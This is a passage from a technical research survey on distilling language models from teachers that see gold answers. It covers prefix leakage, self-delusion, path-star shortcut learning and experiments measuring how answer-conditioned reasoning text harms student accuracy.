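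Filtering on the final verdict makes the leakage worse. If the teacher always follows its plan, keeping only the responses with the right verdict leaves 90% of the text, and the cue is correct in all of it. The filter raises the information in the cue from 0.53 bits to 1 bit.

The student can also lose ability it already had. Suppose the question contains evidence that points to the right verdict 70% of the time, and that its errors are unrelated to the cue's. When the evidence and the cue disagree in the training text, the cue is right more often, so the student learns to follow the cue. In use, the student picks a plan that agrees with its evidence only 66% of the time, as in the teacher's text. If it then gives the verdict that its training makes likelier, its accuracy is 56%, although the evidence alone would have given 70%. If it also always chose the likeliest plan, its accuracy would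 return to 70%, but it would be 95% confident because it would treat its own plan as a second, independent piece of evidence.

Leakage through the shared prefix matters for any later segment that reports confidence. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a response consists of reasoning, an answer and a confidence score from 1 to 100. The training procedure replaces the score with a better one, taken from a probe that reads the model's internal activations just before the answer, and rewrites the reasoning so that its wording fits the new score. If a developer took the score from the gold answer instead, the rewritten reasoning would hint at whether the model's answer was right, and the student would learn to base its confidence on the tone of the reasoning, which it can't set correctly on its own.

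### Many weak cues

A reviewer might catch a cue that matches the gold verdict 90% of the time, but weaker cues are much harder to spot. Suppose a plan contains 25 small choices, such as which fact comes first or whether a sentence begins with "however", and each choice matches the verdict 60% of the time. One such choice carries only 0.03 bits of information about the verdict. But if their errors are independent, a majority vote over all 25 is right about 85% of the time, and together the choices carry about 0.49 bits, almost as much as the 90% cue.

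Treating the 25 wording choices as independent probably overstates how much they reveal together. If they always agreed, they would reveal no more about the answer than one of them does, and real wording choices probably fall somewhere in between. Even so, checking sentences one at a time can't show that a plan is free of the answer, because each sentence could pass the check while the plan as a whole reveals the answer.

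Cues that depend on the same answer also tend to agree with each other. If each cue in the teacher's text matches the answer 90% of the time and one points to A, a second will also point to A 82% of the time. The student learns this pattern. Its first cue is equally likely to point to either answer, but later cues tend to agree with the first, so the response seems to accumulate evidence for that answer.

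### When a model's own actions are not evidence

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain this mistake with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box contains the prize always opens that box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

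When the model chooses, it picks a box at random, which is the best it can do. It then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because in the training data, opening box 1 meant that the prize was in box 1. The correct probability is still one half. This error is called self-delusion.

The correction is to leave one term out of Bayes' rule. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ an action and $o$ what the model observes afterwards. If an expert who knew $\theta$ chose the action, then

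$$P(\theta \mid a,o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta,a)$$

If the model chose the action without knowing $\theta$, then

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta,a)$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an action that someone set from outside. An action is evidence about a hidden fact only if whoever chose it knew something about that fact, but what happens after the action is evidence whether or not they did.

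Their second example has five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model begins by pulling arm 3 and wins nothing. The probability that arm 3 is best should fall from 0.20 to 0.08. A model that treats its own pull as the expert's raises it to 0.33, because it counts the choice as stronger evidence than the loss. In one run of 20 rounds, such a model pulled arm 3 nineteen times and won five times. It settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs they show. In three runs with the corrected rule, the model tried more arms at first and ended up mostly on the best one.

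For a language model, the user's words are observations and its own earlier words are actions. A student trained on teacher-written text has no reason to treat the two differently, because the teacher wrote all the earlier words it saw. Some of the student's own text is still worth relying on. For example, writing "3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12" helps it answer because the line works out something the question already determined, but a plan that merely leans towards one answer doesn't help in this way.

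Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible when the observations reveal the hidden fact, and serious when the observations are ambiguous. By that standard, an easy sum is safe, and the risk is greatest on hard questions, where developers most want to use gold answers.

Their remedy is to let the model choose its own action during training and then have the expert show what it would have done in the same situation. The loss compares the model's prediction with the expert's action, but the sequence continues from the model's action. On-policy self-distillation has this structure. The remedy needs an expert who can respond to the model's choices. They consider the problem open when only recorded demonstrations are available, since no amount of data or model capacity removes the bias.

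*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* shows when this error outweighs the feedback, using similar five-armed tasks. At some settings, the off-policy learner picked an arm at random and kept repeating it, so it was right one time in five even after 2,000 steps of contrary feedback. A small change in the noise could switch it from success to failure, because the outcome depends on which of the two is larger. In the slot-machine example above, each pull of a wrong arm adds 1.79 to the logarithm of its odds against an untried arm, because the learner mistakes the pull for the expert's, while the feedback subtracts only 0.55 on average.

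Making the expert less reliable helped the off-policy learner cope with a wider range of feedback noise. A weaker expert gives weaker cues, so the learner has less to misread. In another test in the same paper, two simulated robots had to run at a speed known only to the expert. Giving the off-policy learner its last five steps of history made its performance drop sharply, but the on-policy learner had no such drop.

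Neither work involved training a language model, so they establish the mechanism but not the size of its effect in text. But a student trained on answer-informed text faces the same problem.

### When the question does fix the answer

In most mathematics problems, the question determines the answer, so strictly speaking the plan adds no information, but teacher-written text can still do harm. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows this with a simple puzzle whose input contains everything needed to solve it.

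The puzzle is a graph shaped like a star, with several arms leading out from a central node. The model receives the centre, a goal at the end of one arm, and a shuffled list of all the connections. It must write the path from the centre to the goal. For example, if the arms are 5–2–8–6 and 5–9–1–4 and the goal is 6, the correct output is 5, 2, 8, 6.

Only the first step away from the centre is hard. To choose 2 over 9, the model must trace the path back from 6 to 8 to 2. The later steps are easy in training because the model always has the correct earlier nodes in its prefix. After "5, 2", it only has to find the connection that starts at 2 and copy its other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

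The researchers trained several models, including a pretrained GPT-2, on 200,000 examples until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same size, the models found the right path about as often as guessing would, which is half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. They had failed to learn the first step, but when given a random first node, they followed that node's arm to its end almost every time, even when it led away from the goal.

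Two further experiments support the explanation. In one, the researchers replaced the revealed path with placeholder tokens, so the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. Most models then failed to fit even the training data, but some solved the easier graphs completely. In the other, the model wrote the path backwards from the goal, which makes every step a simple look-up. Even small models trained from scratch solved this version of the task.

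The student in the lighthouse example never saw its teacher search. Here the text shows the right first step, but most of the student's loss falls on the easy tokens after it. The student may memorise or guess the few tokens that required insight. This risk applies to any training on correct solutions, whether or not their author saw the answer first.

### Replies to the path-star result

Frydenlund (2024) reproduced the failure in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, then trained a model to predict only the first node. The model still failed, even though no shortcut was available. So the shortcut blocks learning only indirectly, by using up the training signal from the later nodes, which might otherwise have taught the model to trace an arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan ran the same test in the final version of their paper.

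The input layout also mattered a great deal. Putting the goal before the graph and keeping each arm's connections together made the task learnable in every trial, for graphs with two to five arms.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, went further by getting models to learn the task with ordinary next-token training and fully shuffled connections. One method hid or replaced some of the revealed nodes during training, another varied the length of the arms, and a third sometimes asked for a node partway along an arm. The last two work even though they leave the shortcut available, so blocking it isn't necessary. Frydenlund argues that all three work because they let the model practise easier versions of the hard step first.

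Frydenlund concludes that the failure probably won't carry over to complex tasks, or will at least be weaker there. This seems plausible for varied training data, which contains problems of many sizes. But the experiments used small models and graphs with at most five arms, and every method failed as the graphs grew. The results show that the original failure is fragile, but not that real reasoning data avoids it.

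Changing the training text or the objective can also enable a model to solve the puzzle. Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, copied a few later nodes of the path to before the first step. On graphs with short arms, accuracy rose to 100%, from 50% with two arms, 20% with five and 5% with twenty. With two longer arms, it reached 91%, but only when the model first wrote its own guess at the later nodes. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100% accuracy on every graph size tested, for a model trained to predict its own future internal states as well as the next token.

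Thankaraj and colleagues also put part of the answer early in the text, but their success doesn't contradict the worry about informed plans. The graph determines the copied nodes, and the model has to predict them itself, so it can learn to produce them correctly. The judge's plan depended on a verdict that the student couldn't work out, so practice wouldn't teach the student to write that plan correctly.

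Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) found that models can solve even very large star graphs when they memorise one fixed graph in their weights instead of reading a new one each time (*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*). The original failure is therefore specific to graphs that the model first sees in the prompt, which is also where a student first sees a new mathematics problem.

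### Why removing a token's loss is not enough

A developer might keep the informed plan in the training text but remove the loss on its tokens, so that the student isn't trained to write it. But the student learns to use the plan to predict everything after it, so the answer can still influence later segments through the shared prefix.

In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured these two effects separately. They replaced about 10% of the tokens in training text, either with random words or with plausible wrong ones chosen by a small language model. Some models were trained to predict the replacement tokens but never had them in the prefix, while others had them in the prefix but were never trained to predict them. The plausible tokens did less damage than the random ones when used as targets, but more when used as context.

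Removing the loss on the plausible wrong tokens did not reduce the damage, even though the researchers knew exactly where those tokens were. Marking the same positions in the input as unreliable undid about 40% of the damage. These were corrupted web texts with no gold answers, so the percentages are weak evidence about informed plans. But the mechanism is the same, and a fluent, sensible-looking plan resembles the plausible replacements more than the random ones.

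### Prefixes the student wrote

The channel closes when the student writes the prefix without the answer. With its weights fixed, the student's text depends only on the question and chance, so

$$I(Y;\text{prefix} \mid X)=0$$

In the judge example, the student writes a plan that points to A or B at random, and a teacher that has the gold verdict scores the text that follows. The teacher favours the right verdict whichever way the plan points. When its predictions are averaged over the possible verdicts, as in the marginal teacher, the result no longer depends on the plan, so the student learns to ignore its own plan.

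Similar methods can differ in whether the shared prefix gives the student the answer. *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (2026) cuts off a student's failed attempt just before the error and has the student write the next 100 tokens. Both models receive the same student-written prefix, and only the teacher also receives a hint. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds the correct response to the teacher's prompt alone, but it also takes the shared prefixes from that response. The student therefore receives the answer piece by piece as training text, even though its prompt doesn't include the answer.

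Even text the student wrote itself carries information about the answer if developers use gold answers to decide which responses to keep. Suppose the judge's student produces many responses, each time tossing its coin and following its own plan. Half of the responses are right, and in that half the plan always points to the right verdict. Hossain and colleagues' method OASIS selects text in this way, applying the teacher's scores only to responses with a verified final answer. A teacher with a strong preference for the right verdict would then always appear to agree with the plan.

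The answer can also enter the prefix through the student's weights. If the student has memorised the answer to a training question, it can write that answer into the prefix the next time it attempts the question.

Training one segment can also change the others. Suppose a teacher that has seen the answer scores only the plan. The student learns to write plans like the teacher's, which may go straight to one suspect line when the student should check several. The later segments receive no answer-informed signal, but they build on these plans, and a network trained on ordinary text already tends to follow a confidently worded plan. All segments also share the same weights, so learning to plan differently may directly change how the student reasons.

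A long stretch of mistakes in a student-written prefix can also prevent even an informed teacher from reaching a correct answer. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) studied this by having teachers finish responses that students had begun and comparing successful attempts with failed ones. Its method therefore uses the teacher's scores on all of a successful response but only on the early part of a failed one, so which scores it uses again depends on the gold answer.

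### The cost of keeping the answer out

If the teacher is the student's own network and neither its prompt nor the prefix contains any trace of the answer, it has the same information as the student and can't identify the right verdict any better. Any advantage in knowledge must come from the teacher's prompt, the prefix or the selection of responses, and each of these can leak the answer.

Hossain and colleagues' experiment with interrupted responses fits this. On failed attempts, an empty space in place of the reference solution gave the smaller model no advantage, and a solution to an unrelated problem lowered its success rate from 37% to 32%.

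A teacher can change the student even when it has no extra information about the question. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) gave the teacher a solution to the wrong problem, and the student's accuracy still rose by nearly four points on both AMC mathematics problems and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. That was about a third of the gain from the full method. Seeing any solution probably shifts the teacher's style or makes it commit to an answer sooner, and the student can copy that without learning anything about the particular question.

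The full method suggests a way around the dilemma because it uses no gold answers. The model attempts a question many times, and the teacher receives a solution that reaches the most common answer. That answer depends only on the question and chance, so it contains no information that the student couldn't have found with more attempts. The teacher's advantage comes from extra computation, as it does in ordinary distillation from a larger model. However, the most common answer is sometimes wrong, and the teacher then passes the error on to the student.

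## Experiments with training text written while the answer was visible

Lee and colleagues measured the harm from answer-informed training text by changing only the prompt that produced it. They had Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that writes long reasoning before it answers, solve a set of mathematics problems under two prompts, one containing only the problem and one that also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that reaches it. They sampled two solutions per problem under each prompt and kept the first with a correct final answer. They dropped any problem that lacked a correct solution under either prompt.

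This left 935 problems, each with one solution written without the gold answer (answer-blind) and one written with it (answer-conditioned). They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set of solutions, with identical settings and only the problem as input, and repeated this with three random seeds. STaR's hints also add problems that the model would otherwise have missed, so comparing training with and without hints mixes two effects. Here both students had the same problems, number of solutions and filter, so any difference between them comes from the prompt used to write the solutions.

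| Test | Answer-blind student | Answer-conditioned student | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition problems | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| GSM8K, grade-school word problems | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| Minerva, harder quantitative problems | 48.7% | 38.5% | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% | about 27 |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple-choice science | 37.6% | 40.2% | −2.6 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge | 54.8% | 54.0% | 0.8 |

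Before any training, Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500. Answer-blind training left that score unchanged, so the experiment mostly measures damage to a skill the model already had. The 2024 and 2025 AIME together contain only sixty problems, but the gap was between 26.7 and 28.3 points with every seed.

The differences on the multiple-choice tests are within noise. Lee and colleagues attribute this to choosing an option needing little derivation. That is plausible for MMLU, which is largely recall, but less so for GPQA, where many questions take several steps. Another possibility is that the damage didn't carry over to a different format, because both students had trained only on mathematics with free-form answers. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train students on answer-conditioned text for multiple-choice questions. Developers do use such text. In *See, Think, Learn*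 (2025), a model that reads images is shown the correct option and explains why each of the others is wrong, then trains on those explanations without the correct option in its prompt.

### Solutions that state the answer early

The two sets of solutions differ most clearly in where the answer first appears. Lee and colleagues define the answer-first rate as the share of solutions that state the final answer within the first fifth of the reasoning. This rate was 47% for the answer-conditioned solutions and 26% for the answer-blind ones. The answer appeared within the first twentieth of the reasoning in 42% of the answer-conditioned solutions and 13% of the answer-blind ones.

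The answer-conditioned solutions were also about 5,800 characters shorter on average, and shorter training text could itself make a student worse. To test this, Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind solution to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart and trained another student on the shortened solutions. That student scored 95.0% on MATH-500, so length explains almost none of the penalty.

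Lee and colleagues then split the answer-conditioned solutions into 438 that stated the answer early and 497 that stated it later or not at all, and trained a student on each group. Averaged over three seeds, the student trained on the early group scored 67% on MATH-500 and the one trained on the late group scored 85%. The two groups cover different problems, and a model may state an answer early because the problem is easy, so they also trained students on the answer-blind solutions to the same two groups of problems. Those students did about equally well. After subtracting the small difference between them, the early group's score was still 16.9 points lower than the late group's.

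The late-answer solutions also did harm. In the run where Lee and colleagues compared each group with its answer-blind counterpart, the early-answer group lost 29.8 points and the late-answer group lost 8.6. Filtering out every early-answer solution would therefore discard nearly half the data and still leave a sizeable penalty.

In a further test, they deleted only the line in each early solution that first stated the answer. This typically removed about 300 characters, or 1.4% of the text. A student trained on what remained scored 88.8%, recovering 83% of the loss. The deleted line probably did harm because it was in the prefix, so the student learned to rely on an early answer that is always correct in training but often a guess in use.

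The students' own responses fit this explanation. On MATH-500, with only the question in the prompt, the answer-conditioned student stated its eventual answer within the first fifth of its reasoning 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the answer-blind student and 38.7% for the untrained model. The gap remained on questions that all three answered correctly, at 45.2% against 35.8%. Part of the gap arises because the answer-conditioned student wrote longer responses, so the first fifth covers more text. When Lee and colleagues used a fixed number of characters instead, the gap on these questions shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

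The answer-conditioned student gave its answer early in 74% of its wrong responses and 45% of its correct ones. A student that guesses and then writes reasoning to support the guess would produce this pattern, although hard questions might produce it in other ways.

Early guessing doesn't explain the whole penalty, because many responses never reached an answer. The student trained on early-answer solutions gave no usable answer to 15.4% of the test questions, compared with 1.6% for the student trained on late-answer solutions. In the main experiment, the penalty on questions where both students finished was 7.3 to 9.5 points, depending on the seed. So roughly half of the 16-point penalty comes from responses that ran on without finishing.

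### The request to reach a given answer

The answer-conditioned prompt included both the gold answer and a request for reasoning that reaches it. To separate their effects, Lee and colleagues kept the answer visible but replaced the request with neutral wording that did not ask the model to work towards the answer. The penalty on MATH-500 fell from 16.2 points to between 0.7 and 4.3. Seeing the answer therefore accounts for at most about a quarter of the penalty, and the request to rationalise accounts for the rest.

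These smaller penalties may be slightly too low because Lee and colleagues trained the neutral-prompt students with a memory-saving variant of their procedure. An answer-blind student trained with that variant scored 96.2%, about a point higher than usual. Correcting for this raises the share due to visibility to at most a third, which doesn't change the conclusion.

They also told the model to derive the result from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end. This removed about two-thirds of the penalty. The resulting solutions had an answer-first rate between those of the other two sets, so the model only partly followed the instruction.

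This result may not hold for harder problems. Qwen3-8B had already solved all 935 problems without help, so under a neutral prompt it could solve them again without using the answer. On a problem it can't solve alone, it may need the answer to produce a solution that passes the filter, and it might reason backward from the answer under any prompt.

*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) provides independent evidence that models work towards an answer they are given. The researchers replaced the gold answer in the teacher's prompt with a randomly chosen wrong one and counted how often the teacher's solution reached that wrong answer. Teachers conditioned on gold answers did so four to five times as often as teachers guided by a learned prompt. The experiment tested only the teacher's text, so it supports Lee and colleagues' account of how the text goes wrong but doesn't replicate their training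 result.

### Other models, teachers and tasks

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven more reasoning models, each trained on its own solutions. The second column gives the answer-first rate of the answer-conditioned solutions minus that of the answer-blind ones, in percentage points.

| Model | Rise in answer-first rate | Answer-blind student, MATH-500 | Answer-conditioned student, MATH-500 |
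|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 89.6% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 94.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 92.2% | 74.6% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 89.7% | 82.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 92.2% | 83.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 65.8% | 64.6% |

The penalty grows with the rise in the answer-first rate. The correlation is 0.96, although with eight models the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 0.99. Lee and colleagues left out a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, because both of its students fell below 5%. The correlation is strong enough that a developer might use the rate to screen a teacher before training.

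Unlike Qwen3-8B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had room to improve. It scored 79.6% before training, and answer-conditioned text raised that by less than three points, while answer-blind text raised it by ten. A developer who saw only the smaller improvement would not notice anything wrong. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, answer-conditioned text did almost no worse than answer-blind text, but answer-blind training had itself lowered the model's score by twelve points.

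The harm also occurs when the teacher and student come from different model families. Training on answer-conditioned solutions from Nemotron lowered a Qwen3-8B student's score by 14.8 points, and training on those from GLM lowered it by 10.2. A smaller Qwen student lost an average of 6.9 points when trained on the larger Qwen model's solutions, but the losses for the three seeds were 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0, so that average is unreliable.

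For code, the gold answer was a reference program, and a solution was correct if it passed the tests. Students trained on answer-conditioned text solved 58.8% of the problems in MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks, compared with 68.3% for students trained on answer-blind text. Similar to the pattern in mathematics, 13% of the answer-conditioned solutions contained a verbatim piece of the reference program in the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 1.3% of the answer-blind ones.

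These results are strong evidence that the prompt caused the harm in models of up to 14 billion parameters trained once on several hundred solutions. They are not evidence about much larger models or about on-policy training, where a teacher's early answer never enters the prefix.

### Instructions and filters that hide the source

Developers often try to prevent leakage by telling the teacher not to mention what it has been shown. *IdeaAnchor* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several such instructions on an open-ended task in which a model reads the titles and abstracts of five to seven papers and proposes a research project. During training, the model also sees a specification, taken from a real later paper, that explains how that paper built on the earlier ones and lists criteria for a good proposal.

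They generated 50 proposals with Qwen3-8B under each strategy, searched them for phrases such as "the rubric says", and read them all. A separate model judged how many of the hidden criteria each proposal met.

| How the specification enters the prompt | Proposals that refer to it | Hidden criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, with no precautions | 100% | 84% |
| As things the model has already observed in its reading | 0% | 100% |
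| As qualities that the proposal should have | 4% | 100% |
| As material for criticising a first draft | 4% | 100% |
| Through stages of exploring, reflecting and refining | 4% | 96% |
| As a set of weights for what to emphasise | 2% | 70% |
| As single keywords | 0% | 52% |

(In the critique and staged strategies, the 4% consists of false alarms, where the proposal used the word "criterion" in its ordinary sense.)

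Chen and colleagues consider the second strategy close to ideal because it removes every mention of the specification without losing quality, where quality means agreement with the hidden specification. A proposal that meets all the criteria therefore still contains what the specification asked for, but presents it as the model's own insight. On a separate benchmark with a stricter judge, the same model met 10.9% of the criteria without the specification, so it would rarely have arrived at this content by itself. The prompt also states that the model has "observed several important trends and gaps", and a student trained on the result learns to claim such observations after reading only a few abstracts.

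Some of this content is worth learning, since training on text from the second strategy raised the model's benchmark score to 16.3%, and human judges usually preferred the trained model's proposals to the untrained model's. But Chen and colleagues didn't train students on text from the other strategies, so we can't tell from their comparison which strategy produces the best student, or whether any of them reduces answer-equivalent leakage.

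*GATES* (Stein, Huang and Goldstein, 2026) combines an instruction with a filter. The teacher answers mathematics questions with a source document in its prompt, and the student must answer without the document. The teacher's prompt forbids any mention of "the document, passage, or text", and the researchers also drop questions that refer to the document and teacher solutions that mention it. The method has no gold answers, so the teacher attempts each question eight times. The student trains only on questions where at least four attempts agree, using the attempts that gave the common answer.

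Without this agreement test, the trained model scored 74% on held-out questions when it had the document and 54% when it didn't. With the test, it scored 68% and 62%. Stein and colleagues think the untested solutions depended on the document implicitly, for instance because the teacher could recover from a bad step by rereading it. If so, a search for the word "document" would miss this leakage. But there were only 50 held-out questions, so the improvement from 54% to 62% is four questions. The agreement test also removes wrong answers, which could explain the improvement without any leakage. Stein and colleagues call the filter essential, but they never trained a student without it.

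Lee and colleagues' results show more clearly what a filter for explicit mentions misses. The most harmful line in their solutions simply stated the answer, without mentioning a source. The same line can also be harmless. On the problems where the answer-conditioned solution stated the answer early, 49% of the answer-blind solutions did so too, and the student trained on those did well. Presumably the model had stated the answer early on problems it could solve quickly. Whether an early answer does harm seems to depend on whether the model could have known it without being told. A filter can't determine that from the text alone.

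### Problems the model cannot solve alone

Developers mainly show a model the answer when it has failed to find it. To imitate this, Lee and colleagues took the correct solutions Qwen3-8B had written without seeing the answer and, as STaR does, added solutions written with the answer visible for the problems it had failed. The added solutions made up 46% of the combined set. The student trained on this set scored 91.2% on MATH-500, against 95.2% when it trained only on the solutions written without the answer. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the drop was 1.5 points. Adding data on harder problems thus made both students worse, though by much less than in the main experiment.

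An earlier method avoids most of this text by replacing it. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, introduce TRICE, which treats the reasoning as an unobserved variable $z$ between the question $x$ and the gold answer $y$. To make correct answers more likely, the model should train on reasoning drawn from

$$p(z \mid x,y)\;\propto\;p(z \mid x)\,c(z,y)$$

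where $c(z,y)$ is 1 if the reasoning ends in the gold answer and 0 otherwise. This is the distribution of the model's own answer-blind attempts, restricted to those that turn out correct. A model with the answer in its prompt writes from a different distribution, which may favour reasoning that the student would almost never produce.

TRICE begins with one solution per question, generated with the answer visible. Each time a question comes up, the model attempts it without the answer, and a correct attempt permanently replaces the stored solution. If the model solves a question one time in twenty, this takes about twenty attempts. The original solutions remain only for questions the model hasn't yet solved on its own.

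With a Google PaLM 2 model, TRICE averaged 72.8% on 27 reasoning tasks, and STaR averaged 62.0%. On GSM8K, TRICE scored 74.7% and STaR scored 53.5%. The comparison is weak evidence against hints, because STaR also trained repeatedly on one fixed set of solutions and tended to memorise them. Phan and colleagues regard STaR's use of hinted text as a minor difference. Sampling several attempts written without seeing the answer and keeping the correct ones scored 77.9% on GSM8K, higher than either method.

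They also trained the model that writes with the answer in view, and its text failed in another way. The model reasoned almost exactly as it would have without the answer, often incorrectly, and then added the gold answer at the end.

Some uses of answer-conditioned text have succeeded. In *ExPO*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) had a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model explain the correct answer to each problem, and added training on these explanations to GRPO. On the hardest level of the MATH test set, the model solved 23% of problems within four attempts, compared with 2% for GRPO alone and 12% for GRPO with expert-written solutions. Zhou and colleagues argue that the model learns more from its own explanations because they are closer to what it would normally write.

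This doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues couldn't compare hinted text with correct solutions written without seeing the answer, which were scarce on these problems, so they showed only that hinted text can be much better than no useful signal. GRPO also makes the student's own wrong attempts less likely, which may correct a habit of guessing early. Zhou and colleagues' theory is less reassuring, because it defines an explanation as useful if it raises the model's probability of the gold answer, and an explanation that opens by stating the answer fully meets that definition.

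Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, address this problem directly. They train a seven-billion-parameter teacher to write explanations with the full solution in its prompt. Its reward has two parts:

$$r = r^{\mathrm{SS}} - \lambda\, r^{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The first part, $r^{\mathrm{SS}}$, is high when the student assigns the solution a high probability given the question and the explanation. By itself, it would reward a teacher for copying out the solution. The second part, $r^{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures the KL divergence between the teacher's next-token predictions, made with the solution in view, and the student's, made without it. It combines the average divergence over the explanation with the largest divergence at any single token, so one sudden appearance of the answer is penalized even in a long text. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance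 between the two parts.

Students trained on these explanations did better than students trained on edited solutions from far larger models that hadn't seen the answer. Across AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA, a 7-billion-parameter student averaged 49.5% against 46.6%, and a 32-billion-parameter student 73.2% against 71.5%. With only 1,000 training problems, the larger student's lead grew to nearly six points. The two sets of text came from different teachers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the solution. But it does show that text written with the answer visible can make good training material when the teacher's reward penalises steps to which a student without the solution would assign a low probability.

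## Experiments with a teacher that sees the answer and scores the student's text

In on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), the teacher only scores the student's text, so it can't put the answer into the prefix. Students still learn to mention solutions they were never given. Yang and colleagues found that these mentions increased throughout 100 steps of OPSD, while validation accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

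The student was Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model that handles images as well as text. It trained on questions that a smaller Qwen model had failed in all four attempts. The teacher's prompt contained a verified solution from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. On five tests of reasoning about images, the student averaged 51.5% before training, 52.5% with OPSD and 53.9% with GRPO. In line with the original recipe, the OPSD run used a learning rate ten times that of the GRPO run. The higher rate may have hastened both the peak and the decline.

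### References to a solution the student never saw

Yang and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between teacher and student on the student's own text. With a larger teacher that saw only the question, the divergence fell steadily. With OPSD, it dropped for a few steps and then stayed near its starting level. They interpret this plateau as the loss floor in their KL decomposition.

The plateau has other possible causes. The teacher received a copy of the student's weights every ten steps, so it changed as the student did. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also reports a divergence that levels off above zero in ordinary on-policy distillation, where the teacher has no hidden information. A plateau is therefore weak evidence of leakage unless other evidence, such as the count of overt references, also supports it.

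To find out how the solution reaches the student, they narrowed the training signal in two ways. One variant used only the teacher's most probable token as the target. The other used only the student's most probable token and weighted its update by the probability the teacher gave it. References to the hidden solution increased during training with both variants. They were most frequent with the teacher's top token, less frequent with ordinary OPSD, and least frequent with the student's top token.

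Yang and colleagues explain this order by "leakage bandwidth", the effective number of token positions at which solution-specific information enters the direction of the update. Ordinary OPSD has the widest bandwidth, because the teacher's preferences affect every word in the vocabulary, yet it didn't leak most. They add that the teacher's top token carries hidden information in its most concentrated form. That may be true, but then bandwidth alone doesn't predict the order.

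The teacher's general habits could again explain this more simply. Suppose that at some point in the text the teacher gives "reference" a probability of 0.4, more than any other word, whichever solution is in its prompt. Ordinary OPSD trains the student towards 0.4, while the variant that uses the teacher's top token trains it towards 1. The variant that uses the student's top token seldom teaches the word, because that token is rarely "reference" at first.

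The problem also occurs in models that work only with text. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) trains Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition mathematics and reports that some of the resulting students wrote "the given solution" when their prompt contained only a question.

### Losses on long reasoning

Counting overt references misses subtler changes in how a student reasons. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, looked for such changes in thinking models, which write long passages of trial, checking and correction before they answer. They trained five with OPSD on 15,000 mathematics problems, with the full reference solution in the teacher's prompt. They tested the students on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the 2025 HMMT, a competition held by Harvard and MIT, giving them 16 attempts at each problem.

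| Model | Average before training | Average after OPSD | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | −17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | −10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | −9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | −5% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | −1% |

Each competition has only 30 problems, and the drop in score for OLMo, the only model here from outside the Qwen family, is too small to be strong evidence. But Kaur and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, and the trained model scored lower than the starting model every time.

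The hidden solution accounts for at least part of the student's decline. When Qwen3-8B taught the 1.7-billion-parameter student with only the question in its prompt, the student's average rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the same teacher also had the reference solution, the student's average fell to 35.0%. The two runs used the same student, teacher and limit on response length, so the 4.2-point difference is the clearest estimate of the solution's effect.

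The student whose teacher had no solution improved despite training under the same 4,096-token limit on responses as the other students. The comparison is therefore also evidence against the explanation that this limit made students lose the ability to reason at length, which could have hurt them on tests where responses could run to 38,912 tokens.

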